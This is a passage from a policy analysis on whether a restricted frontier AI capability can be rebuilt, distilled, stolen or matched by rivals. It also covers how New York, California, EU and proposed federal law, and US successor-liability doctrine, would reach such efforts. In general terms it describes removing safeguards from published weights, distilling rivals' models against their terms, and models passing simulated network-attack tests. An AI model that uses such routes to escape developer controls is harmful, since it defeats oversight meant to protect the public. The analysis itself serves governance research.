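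According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because developers also use compute for experiments, producing artificial training data and reinforcement learning. If a chip like the one in the worked example costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Safe Superintelligence could have paid for several such runs from its first funding round. Learning how to get a leading model from a run that size costs much more, so an estimate based only on the final run makes rebuilding look easier for outsiders than it is. The estimate is less misleading for people who have just left the original developer and already know which experiments failed.

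### How long new companies have taken

Several companies founded by people from leading AI developers have tried to reach the frontier, and their records offer a check on the arithmetic.

| Company | Founded | Early funding | First model near the frontier | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | About $700 million by April 2022 | Claude 3 Opus, early 2024 | About 3 years |
| xAI | March 2023 | About $12 billion by December 2024 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 28 months |
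| Mistral | April 2023 | About €490 million by December 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 months |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $3 billion by April 2025 | None released by the end of 2025 | Over 18 months |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | About $2 billion by July 2025 | None released by the end of 2025 | Over 10 months |

Whether a model is "near the frontier" is a judgment. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60, Claude 2 scored 1.40, and Claude 3 Opus scored 1.67, so Anthropic passed GPT-4 about a year after GPT-4's release. Grok 4 scored 2.51, level with OpenAI's o3. Mistral Large came second to GPT-4 in tests that Mistral published itself, which is weaker evidence.

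Mistral was the quickest, and two of its three founders had recently worked on Meta's first Llama model. Its speed suggests that a small team with recent experience can rebuild something close to its earlier work within a year, if the target is not too expensive. But GPT-4 was almost a year old by then, and others had learned much about how to match it.

It is harder to judge the progress of the companies that haven't released a model. Safe Superintelligence said at its launch that it would not sell any product before it had built a safe superintelligence, so we can't infer from its lack of a release what it has built internally. Thinking Machines started with a service that lets customers adapt existing models. None of the five companies was trying to rebuild a particular withheld model. A team with only that goal could probably move faster, because it could ignore everything else that customers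 want.

### How soon others matched Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. That decision didn't bind other developers, so when their models matched its scores shows how long one company's restraint can delay the spread of a capability.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several models on the same simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), added a result for Kimi K3, an open-weight model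 (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Weights | Date | Average steps (of 32) | Attempts finished (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Released February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | Announced April 7, 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Results published April 30, 2026 | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Released June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
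| Kimi K3 | Open | Released July 16, 2026; weights later | 17 | 1 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 therefore matched Mythos Preview on this test within 23 days of the announcement. It also did so on AISI's shorter expert-level tasks, where Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports an average pass rate of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. (AISI's April post gives Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks, but that figure comes from a different test round.) Unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was already generally available when AISI published its results (Willison, 2026).

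OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic's announcement, because three weeks is much too short to have built it in response. The comparison therefore measures the lead over an independent rival and doesn't show how fast a departing team could rebuild Mythos. Anthropic also kept improving its model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same test in 6 of 10 attempts.

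No open-weight model had matched even the original version by the time of the joint assessment, which the two institutes last updated on August 12. Kimi K3 appeared 100 days after Mythos Preview and was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. With only ten attempts, the difference between one success and three is weak evidence, but the average number of steps differs in the same direction. Kimi K3 also trailed on another test, scoring 32% while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

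These results roughly fit a broader estimate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Adding four to seven months to April 7 suggests that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of projection because it measured the lag before open-weight developers had to reproduce the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

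How much delay Anthropic's restriction achieved depends on its purpose. If the aim was to keep such a capability out of any generally available product, the delay was about three weeks, though OpenAI could still put safeguards on GPT-5.5 and cut off users who misused it. If the aim was to keep the capability away from people whom no developer can monitor, the delay was more than three months, and perhaps much longer.

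### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks and trains a new model on the answers. These answers can replace much of the private data that a new team lacks. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the compute for a distilled model's final training run doesn't include the work that went into the stronger model. A team that uses distillation may therefore rebuild a capability sooner than the dates in the worked example.

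On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

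People disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The evidence from Kimi K3 is inconclusive. Its developer, Moonshot, is one of the companies accused of distillation, yet the model was still well behind on hacking tests, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why. A student model can learn abilities that its teacher displays in ordinary use but miss those that the teacher rarely displays or that the teacher's safeguards block.

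Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a developer can prevent outsiders from distilling a model by keeping it entirely in-house. An order that allows the model's sale but forbids any larger successor would not prevent distillation. Giving access to only a few chosen organizations carries some risk, because any of them could pass on the outputs.

A developer's unreleased models can also be more capable than the ones outsiders can copy. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's post, an internal Anthropic model from November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's combined measure of capability. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by then, scored 179.4. Rivals have unreleased models too, so public release dates can make a competitor look further behind than it is.

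### Stolen and released weights

Someone with a copy of the weights doesn't have to rebuild anything, and running the model is cheap. AISI's network test allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. These are prices for hosted services, and a very large stolen model would cost more to run, but still far less than it cost to train.

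A thief does not get the original developer's later improvements but can train the copy further, and reinforcement learning can add a lot to an existing model. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. A team with good weights and recent know-how could therefore skip the most expensive part of the work and still produce a better model than the one it stole. Redwood Research observes that a highly capable model appearing without any large training run would look very suspicious. That might help investigators find the thief, but by then the thief may have made more copies.

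When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to steal them. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes them permanently loses these options, as AISI explains, because people can download the files, remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines. Taking down the download page, voluntarily or under a court order, doesn't delete the copies other people already have, and a license restrains only people who obey it or who can be found and sued.

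One partial remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the published model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026. Filtering worked and did little damage to other abilities, but its effect did not necessarily survive further training by someone who had the missing data.

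## Choosing what the law attaches to

A safety rule can apply to a company, to a model, to training above a certain size, or to the chips that do the training. None of these covers every way a capability can move. A rule about one company doesn't apply to people who resign from it, and a rule about one model doesn't apply to a team that trains a new model using what its members remember.

The table shows whether each kind of rule would reach the organization that ends up with the capability.

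| The duty attaches to | Staff found a new company | Another company hires the team | The owner sells the model | An independent rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named company | No | No | No, unless the sale is a sham or the buyer acts in concert with the seller | No |
| Every developer above a certain size | Not while the company is small | If the new employer is large | If the buyer is large | If the rival is large |
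| One model and its copies | Only if they took the weights | Only if they brought the weights | Yes | No |
| Training above a compute threshold | If they need a run that big | If they need a run that big | Only if the buyer trains further | If it needs a run that big |
| Large clusters of chips | If they need to rent one | If someone inspects the employer's own chips | Hardly, since running a model takes few chips | If someone inspects the rival's own chips |

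If the law attaches to hardware, the owners of large data centers might have to find out what each customer is training and turn away anyone without a license. This rule could reach a new company that no regulator had heard of, because the company would have to rent chips from somebody. But a company that owns its chips would be checking on itself, so the government would need to inspect it.

Thresholds for compute and chips also weaken with time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as estimated earlier, a result that takes a company 29,000 chips today would take about 4,800 next year, so a rule that starts at 10,000 chips would not cover a team that repeats the work then.

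### The case for regulating large developers

Many proposals use training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues that laws should instead cover the large companies that develop such models.

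Some people think compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which answers better when it has more time to reason, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Although o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 also used less than that.

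Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the compute used to write that data counts. They would also need a rule for runs that crash and restart from a saved copy. The question is harder if a regulated model discovers a better training method and the developer uses it to build a new model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to keep their training just under the threshold. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would avoid the need to count compute, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

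Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. Rules about the company could make it protect the method, which rules about models would not do. Protecting the method could keep a rival from rebuilding a capability, because the method may be what the rival lacks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later, so regulators approve drugs one by one. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is why much of banking law deals with the bank as a whole. AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers, since they keep changing their models and defending them against new attacks.

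Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

### A team too small to regulate

Suppose 40 researchers leave a regulated developer and found a company. The sample statute covers the company immediately if it plans to spend $1.5 billion in its first year, even if it has no product or revenue, but not if it plans to spend $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high threshold because it spares small companies the cost of compliance and lets regulators, who have few technical experts, concentrate on a handful of developers.

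Ball and Ramakrishnan do answer a related objection, that a large developer could split its spending among several companies to keep each under the limit. Courts can pierce the corporate veil, and banking and labor law have tests for treating related companies as one. They also expect such schemes to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. This is a good answer for a developer with five subsidiaries, but it doesn't help with the 40 researchers, whose company has different owners from their old employer and may be competing against it.

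The paper comes closer to their case when it considers what would happen if models well behind the frontier became dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have "any very good answer" to this. If only a few companies could build such models, separate rules for them might work. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more comfortable recommending heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

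A team that rebuilds a withheld model will often be behind the frontier by the time it finishes, which puts it in an acknowledged gap in the regulation of large developers. Rebuilding will also be less expensive. If the cost of achieving the same result falls almost eightfold a year, a training run that costs $280 million today would cost about $36 million next year, far below a $1 billion threshold. Regulating large developers therefore suits dangers that appear first in the biggest companies, but is much weaker at keeping a known capability from spreading.

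The paper also mentions a mixed approach, in which the law would cover any developer that has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ operations, or at a compute cost of at least $100 million, and then regulate that developer's conduct as a whole. This rule would reach the 40 researchers once they had trained a model that met either threshold, whatever their revenue. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill the month before the paper came out.

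### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, put its duties on "large developers", defined as people or companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute to train such models. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It set no revenue test. The act barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a biological weapon that killed 100 people.

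The act also dealt with sales. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none for itself, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties. The buyer did not have to be a continuation of the seller, and nobody had to prove a motive. But a seller could easily avoid the clause by keeping any of those rights. Neither an acquihire that came with only a license nor theft of the model would have triggered it.

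Distilled models counted as frontier models if the original was a frontier model and the compute for the copy cost more than $5 million. This rule would have caught few imitators, because the duties fell only on large developers. A startup that spent $10 million distilling a rival's frontier model would have had no duties, even though its copy counted as a frontier model. The definition also required the copy to be smaller than the original and to come from supervised learning, in which a model learns from example answers. A copy trained mainly by reinforcement learning might have fallen outside it.

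An earlier draft of the bill, which the New York State Legislature received in March 2025, went further. It required anyone planning a training run that would make them a large developer to write and publish a safety protocol before the run began. It also required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and this would frustrate penalties or an injunction. The bill passed without either provision.

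Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with agreed amendments. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, explains that the amendments brought it much closer to California's law. The amending law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the 2025 text. The new text has no clause on transferred rights or distilled models and no ban on unreasonably risky deployment. The maximum penalty for a first violation falls from $10 million to $1 million.

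The new text puts its duties on "frontier developers", meaning people or companies that have trained a frontier model or have started to. A company that buys a finished model and only runs it therefore has no duties under the act. A buyer that trains the model a little further is harder to classify. The act adds the compute for later changes to the compute for the original run, which suggests that even a small change to a very large model produces another frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the buyer did not use the compute for the original run. On the more natural reading, the buyer becomes a frontier developer only when its own training passes 10²⁶ operations. A legislature that wants the duties to follow the model should say so explicitly.

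The amendment also makes a theft of weights easier to keep secret. Under the 2025 text, a large developer had to report a theft that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, a theft counts as a reportable incident in itself only if it results in death or bodily injury.

New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who owned that much of it or its predecessors in the past five years. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially. These records could help a regulator notice when a new company has the same owners as an earlier one.

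However, only large frontier developers have to file, and a new company without revenue doesn't count as one unless it has a high-revenue affiliate. Publicly traded companies, which now include Anthropic, need to list only owners of 50% or more. The buyer in a sale may not be a frontier developer, and then any record of the sale would have to come from the seller. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any other penalty. That is very little for a company that can afford a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

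### California and the European Union

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, defines a frontier developer in almost the same words as the amended New York act, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, so it leaves the same doubt about a buyer that adds a little training. Gluck notes that it does not require an ownership filing like New York's. Unlike New York's act, it bars frontier developers of any size from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers. Someone who resigned from a large developer over safety would keep that protection in a similar job at a small developer that also trains a frontier model.

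The European Union's AI Act attaches its duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights. There is no revenue test, so a new company has these duties as soon as it offers such a model.

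The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations for a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the developer in this example keeps its training compute secret, the threshold for modifiers may therefore be 20 times lower.

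The test would cover a team that bought a model and retrained it heavily, but not one that used a small amount of training to remove the safeguards, which could be far more dangerous. The Act's rules are stricter for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. A company that puts its own name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider however much compute it used. A similar rule for general-purpose models would cover most buyers of a finished model.

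### What is in force in December 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A similar Illinois law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU AI Act's duties for providers of new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and its timetable allows the Commission to enforce them from August 2026.

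Congress has not overridden the state laws. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On October 22, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described California, New York and Illinois as the states with enacted laws on frontier AI.

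The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead classify a frontier developer as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Officials would repeat the test every month. They could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. As reaching a given capability takes less compute, models with that capability would fall below the compute threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law. The bill went to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there.

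### One new company from 2027 to 2029

Suppose a team leaves a large developer and founds a company with no revenue and no affiliates. In 2027 the company trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it. At the chip prices assumed earlier, the run costs about $280 million. The company earns its first revenue, more than $500 million, in 2028.

California and New York both define a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A developer whose revenue first passes that threshold in one year therefore can't meet the definition until the following year.

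| Year | Revenue in the year before | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | None | Frontier developer, once training starts | Publish a basic report before release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk |
| 2028 | None | Frontier developer | The same |
| 2029 | Over $500 million | Large frontier developer | All of these, and also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments, report on the risks of internal use, file the ownership statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs |

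The basic report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It need not contain any assessment of risk. The act's main penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the company would face no fine under that clause in 2027 or 2028, even if it published nothing. (New York's attorney general might still be able to sue under a general law against persistently illegal business conduct.)

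If a large developer's published framework requires it to withhold a model, the law makes it do so. But the people who left can release an equally capable model in mid-2027 without a framework, because they don't need one until January 1, 2029, about 18 months later.

Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an annual outside audit. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). If Illinois measures revenue as New York does, this company's audit duty begins on April 1, 2029.

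Other rules would have reached the same company at quite different times.

| Rule | When its main duties would begin |
|---|---|
| RAISE bill as introduced in March 2025 | Before training in 2027 |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Before release in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 2027, if the company offers the model in the EU |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute | 2027, if the company plans to spend over $1 billion on research that year |
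| FRONTIER Act | 2028, if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI by then |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | January 1, 2029 |

Suppose the company has spent $1 billion by the end of 2027 and its revenue passes $50 million in February 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would count as large from March 1 and would have to publish a safety framework by May 30, provided that Congress had passed the bill at least a year earlier. A company that rebuilt the model for $400 million would not count as large until it spent more, however much it earned.

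The New York amendment thus moved the main duties of a startup like this one from 2027 to 2029. A company without revenue could still do a lot of harm, because someone can misuse a model that its developer gives away, though perhaps the legislature thought otherwise.

### When an investor counts as an affiliate

The dates change if the company has a high-revenue affiliate. In New York, an affiliate is a person or company that directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. If an affiliate had more than $500 million in revenue in 2026, the new company is a large frontier developer from the day it starts training in 2027.

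The act does not define control, but owning most of the voting shares would surely be enough. A fund with 15% of the shares and one of seven board seats would probably not control the company, however much revenue the fund had. Microsoft would have been a hard case in 2023, because it owned 49% of OpenAI's operating company and supplied its compute but had no board seat. Several funds with small stakes could perhaps count as one person, since the act's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". But investors who merely invest in the same company are not necessarily acting in concert.

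A founder's other businesses can count too. Elon Musk controlled SpaceX, which had billions of dollars in revenue, when he founded xAI in 2023. Under a rule like New York's, xAI would probably have counted as a large developer as soon as it began training a frontier model. The affiliate rule also prevents a developer from escaping its duties by moving its training to a new subsidiary, because the parent's revenue counts. The rule does not help with teams funded by many small investors, as those started by departing researchers often are.

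The FRONTIER Act's definition is narrower, apparently by mistake. It covers control "through an intermediary" but does not mention direct control. Read literally, it leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly, the most common kind of affiliate.

### Binding every developer at once

A legislature need not decide whether a new company continues an old one if both have the same duties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed duties for all frontier developers. They would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

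Under such a rule, an engineer who resigned during the wait would gain little by joining another frontier developer, because that developer would have to wait too once it had a much stronger model. The rule would also apply to an independent rival, which no successor rule can do.

Staff may also find a shared limit easier to accept. A limit on one company sends its customers to rivals and lowers the value of its employees' shares, so staff have more to gain by leaving than they would under a limit on every company. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers might still reject a particular order, since supporting tools is much easier than giving up a project.

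Companies could also try to agree among themselves to slow down, but competitors that jointly restrict what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. AI companies have therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

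Critics have good reason to worry that the costs would burden small developers most. If testing, audits and resident evaluators cost every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $100 million one. Delays are also harder on a newcomer, which has to pay for idle chips with no product to sell, while an established developer can keep selling its current models. A private agreement would be worse than a statute in this respect because the companies would choose the terms themselves.

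The objection is weaker when applied to the wait itself. A rule that delays only developers with much stronger models would delay the leaders first and give smaller companies up to three months to catch up. The leaders' interest in a rule is a good reason to have someone else set the thresholds, but it does not prove that the danger is imaginary.

Legislatures usually protect newcomers by exempting small companies. California and New York exempt them from their main duties, which is why the team in the example could release its model without a safety framework. As a compromise, the March 2025 draft of the RAISE Act required newcomers to publish a safety protocol before a large training run, but the protocol did not have to include the detailed testing procedures required of established developers. A small company can afford to write such a document, and regulators would learn of the run before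 it started. But the protocol would not stop the run. To do that, a legislature would need a power to block training at companies of any size.

Lawmakers could instead keep the exemption for ordinary startups and withdraw it from companies whose founders came from a developer under a safety order. They would then again have to define what counts as a successor, by deciding how many founders must have come from that developer and how recently they must have left.

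## Deciding when a new company counts as the old one

A rule that covers companies founded by a restricted developer's former staff needs a way to tell a continuation of the old business from an ordinary new one. American courts have faced a similar problem for more than a century, usually after a company sold its business and left unpaid creditors or injured customers. They decide mostly by looking at what the new company bought and who owns it.

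### The general rule and its four exceptions

A company that merges with another takes on its debts. If it buys the other company's shares instead, the debts stay with the acquired company. If it buys only the assets, it generally does not take on the seller's debts. *Asset Sales Under Texas Law* (Long 2023) quotes an illustration by the law professor John Matheson, in which someone buys a used car for $9,500. The seller still owes a bank $9,000 on the car loan and hit a pedestrian with the car the week before the sale. Neither the bank nor the pedestrian can collect from the buyer, and if they could, used cars would be hard to sell.

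Without exceptions, though, the owners of an indebted company could escape its debts by selling the business to themselves under a new name. Most states recognize the four exceptions that West lists: assumption, merger in fact, mere continuation and fraud.

Assumption means the buyer agreed to take on the liability. Careful lawyers write sale contracts that list the liabilities the buyer accepts and those it refuses, but in most states a court can also find that the buyer agreed implicitly.

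A merger in fact is a deal that the parties call a sale but works like a merger. California courts have found one where the buyer paid nothing that the seller's creditors could reach. They have also found one where the buyer paid entirely in its own shares and the seller gave these to its shareholders as it closed down. In the second case, the seller's shareholders end up owning part of the buyer. The landlord in the Hunter boot case apparently conceded that it could not use this exception, because the seller and the two buyers had no owners in common.

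To decide whether the fraud exception applies, judges look for signs such as a price below market value or an attempt to hide the sale. West notes that even when a creditor proves fraud, the usual remedy is to reverse the transfer, which does not necessarily make the buyer a successor.

States differ most over mere continuation. Suppose a developer sells its weights, code and brand to a new company for a fair cash price and then dissolves. The new company continues training models and hires 80 of the developer's 100 staff, but none of its officers, directors or shareholders. Someone harmed by one of the developer's models then sues the new company.

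| State | What courts look for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Transfer of nearly all the assets, the end of the old company, a similar name, some of the same officers, directors or employees, and the same business | A strong claim |
| California | Too low a price for the seller's creditors to be paid, or at least one officer, director or shareholder in common | The claim fails |
| Delaware | The same legal entity in substance, shown mainly by common officers, directors or shareholders and by only one company remaining | The claim probably fails |
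| Texas | Nothing, because the legislature abolished this exception | The claim fails |

The California result could easily change, because AI companies usually pay staff partly in shares. If even one of the 80 had owned stock in the old company and received stock in the new one, the two companies would have a shareholder in common.

West complains that New York's factors are present in nearly any sale of a whole business. The criticism is fair, since a buyer normally wants the business's name, staff and customers. But the Hunter case is still undecided, so it isn't yet clear how much risk New York buyers face.

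### The ladder case and two wider tests

On March 24, 1969, Herbert Ray fell from a ladder in a laundry room at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he was working for a contractor. The Alad Corporation, which had made the ladder, had sold its factory, equipment, inventory, name and goodwill the previous July for more than $207,000 in cash, and had dissolved in August.

The buyer put the business into a new company, which it also named Alad Corporation. The factory closed for about a week to count the stock and then reopened with the same workers, making ladders to the same designs. The same sales representatives called on the same customers, and nobody told them to mention the change of owner. The new owners had no experience making ladders, so the old general manager stayed for about six months as a paid consultant.

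Ray sued the new company. Justice Wright, writing for the California Supreme Court in *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977), conceded that none of the four exceptions applied. The buyer had not agreed to pay for injuries from ladders the seller had made, had paid a fair price in cash, had no owners in common with the seller and had no fraudulent purpose. The court still let the claim proceed, for three reasons.

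1. The sale and the dissolution had virtually destroyed Ray's remedy against the original manufacturer. Ray fell more than six months after the old company had distributed its money, and the law had not required it to set anything aside for accidents that hadn't happened yet.
2. The new company could estimate the risk from old ladders and spread the cost. It had the design records, the factory workers and the former manager's advice, so it knew about as much as the old company had. It could buy insurance and add the cost to the price of new ladders.
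3. The new company was profiting from the old company's reputation, so it was fair that it should also bear the liabilities that came with that reputation.

Under the courts' product line test, a company that buys a manufacturing business and continues its product line is liable for defects in units the seller made.

Some other states use a test called continuity of enterprise. According to Cupp and Frost's *Successor Liability for Defective Products*, courts consider whether the management, staff, assets, premises and operations stayed the same, and whether the old company dissolved as soon as it could. They also consider whether the business carried on without a break and presented itself to the public as the same enterprise. Common shareholders help a claimant but are not essential, and a buyer can be liable even if it paid cash. Unlike the product line test, this test does not require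 the buyer to sell the same products.

Both tests are closer to how outsiders see a company. A customer who bought an Alad ladder in 1967 and another in 1969 had no reason to think they came from different companies.

### Resistance to the wider tests

Most states have not followed California. In *Product Line Liability Just Doesn't Fly*, Campbell (2020) counts seven that use the product line test: California, Connecticut, Mississippi, New Jersey, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington. Campbell wrote for lawyers who defend companies, but also reports how courts elsewhere have answered Ray's three reasons. Those courts say the injured person lost a remedy because the old company closed, not because someone bought its factory. They doubt that a small manufacturer can insure ladders or aircraft that another company made. They also point out that the buyer has already paid for the seller's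 reputation, so liability would make it pay twice.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law, took the same side in 1997. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* recognizes only the four traditional exceptions. The notes describe the wider tests as "unfair and socially wasteful" and report that only a small minority of courts use them.

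Cupp and Frost dispute the numbers. In 1999 Cupp found 18 states that used only the traditional exceptions and 13 that used one of the wider tests, and more people lived in the 13. Some of these positions were tentative, because the count included states where the decision came from a lower court or from a federal court applying state law. New York's highest court, for instance, rejected the product line test in 2006, and Alaska adopted continuity of enterprise in 2001. The wider tests are a minority position but are still in regular use. Courts in California, New Jersey, Washington and Pennsylvania have applied the product line test to asbestos claims for more than 40 years, according to K&L Gates' *Recent Appellate Opinion Offers Litigants Reason to Revisit the Application* (2025).

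The law professor Richard Epstein argued in 2002 that if buyers of whole businesses inherit liabilities, owners will sell the business in pieces to different buyers and then liquidate what is left. This objection matters particularly for AI, because a developer could sell its weights to one company and its data-center contracts to another, and let a third hire the researchers. In the Hunter case, the court let the claim proceed against two buyers who had divided the seller's assets between them, so splitting up a business may not always avoid liability. But both buyers had bought something substantial from the seller, and the company that hired an AI developer's researchers might have bought nothing.

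Even in California, the product line test has limits. After a landslide badly damaged an apartment complex in Laguna Niguel, the owner claimed that an engineering firm had been careless in certifying the site, and sued a company that had bought all the firm's assets. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (Sills, 1999), an appeals court refused to extend the test to "mere negligence". A person harmed because an AI developer tested a model carelessly would probably face the same obstacle, unless a court treated the model as a defective product.

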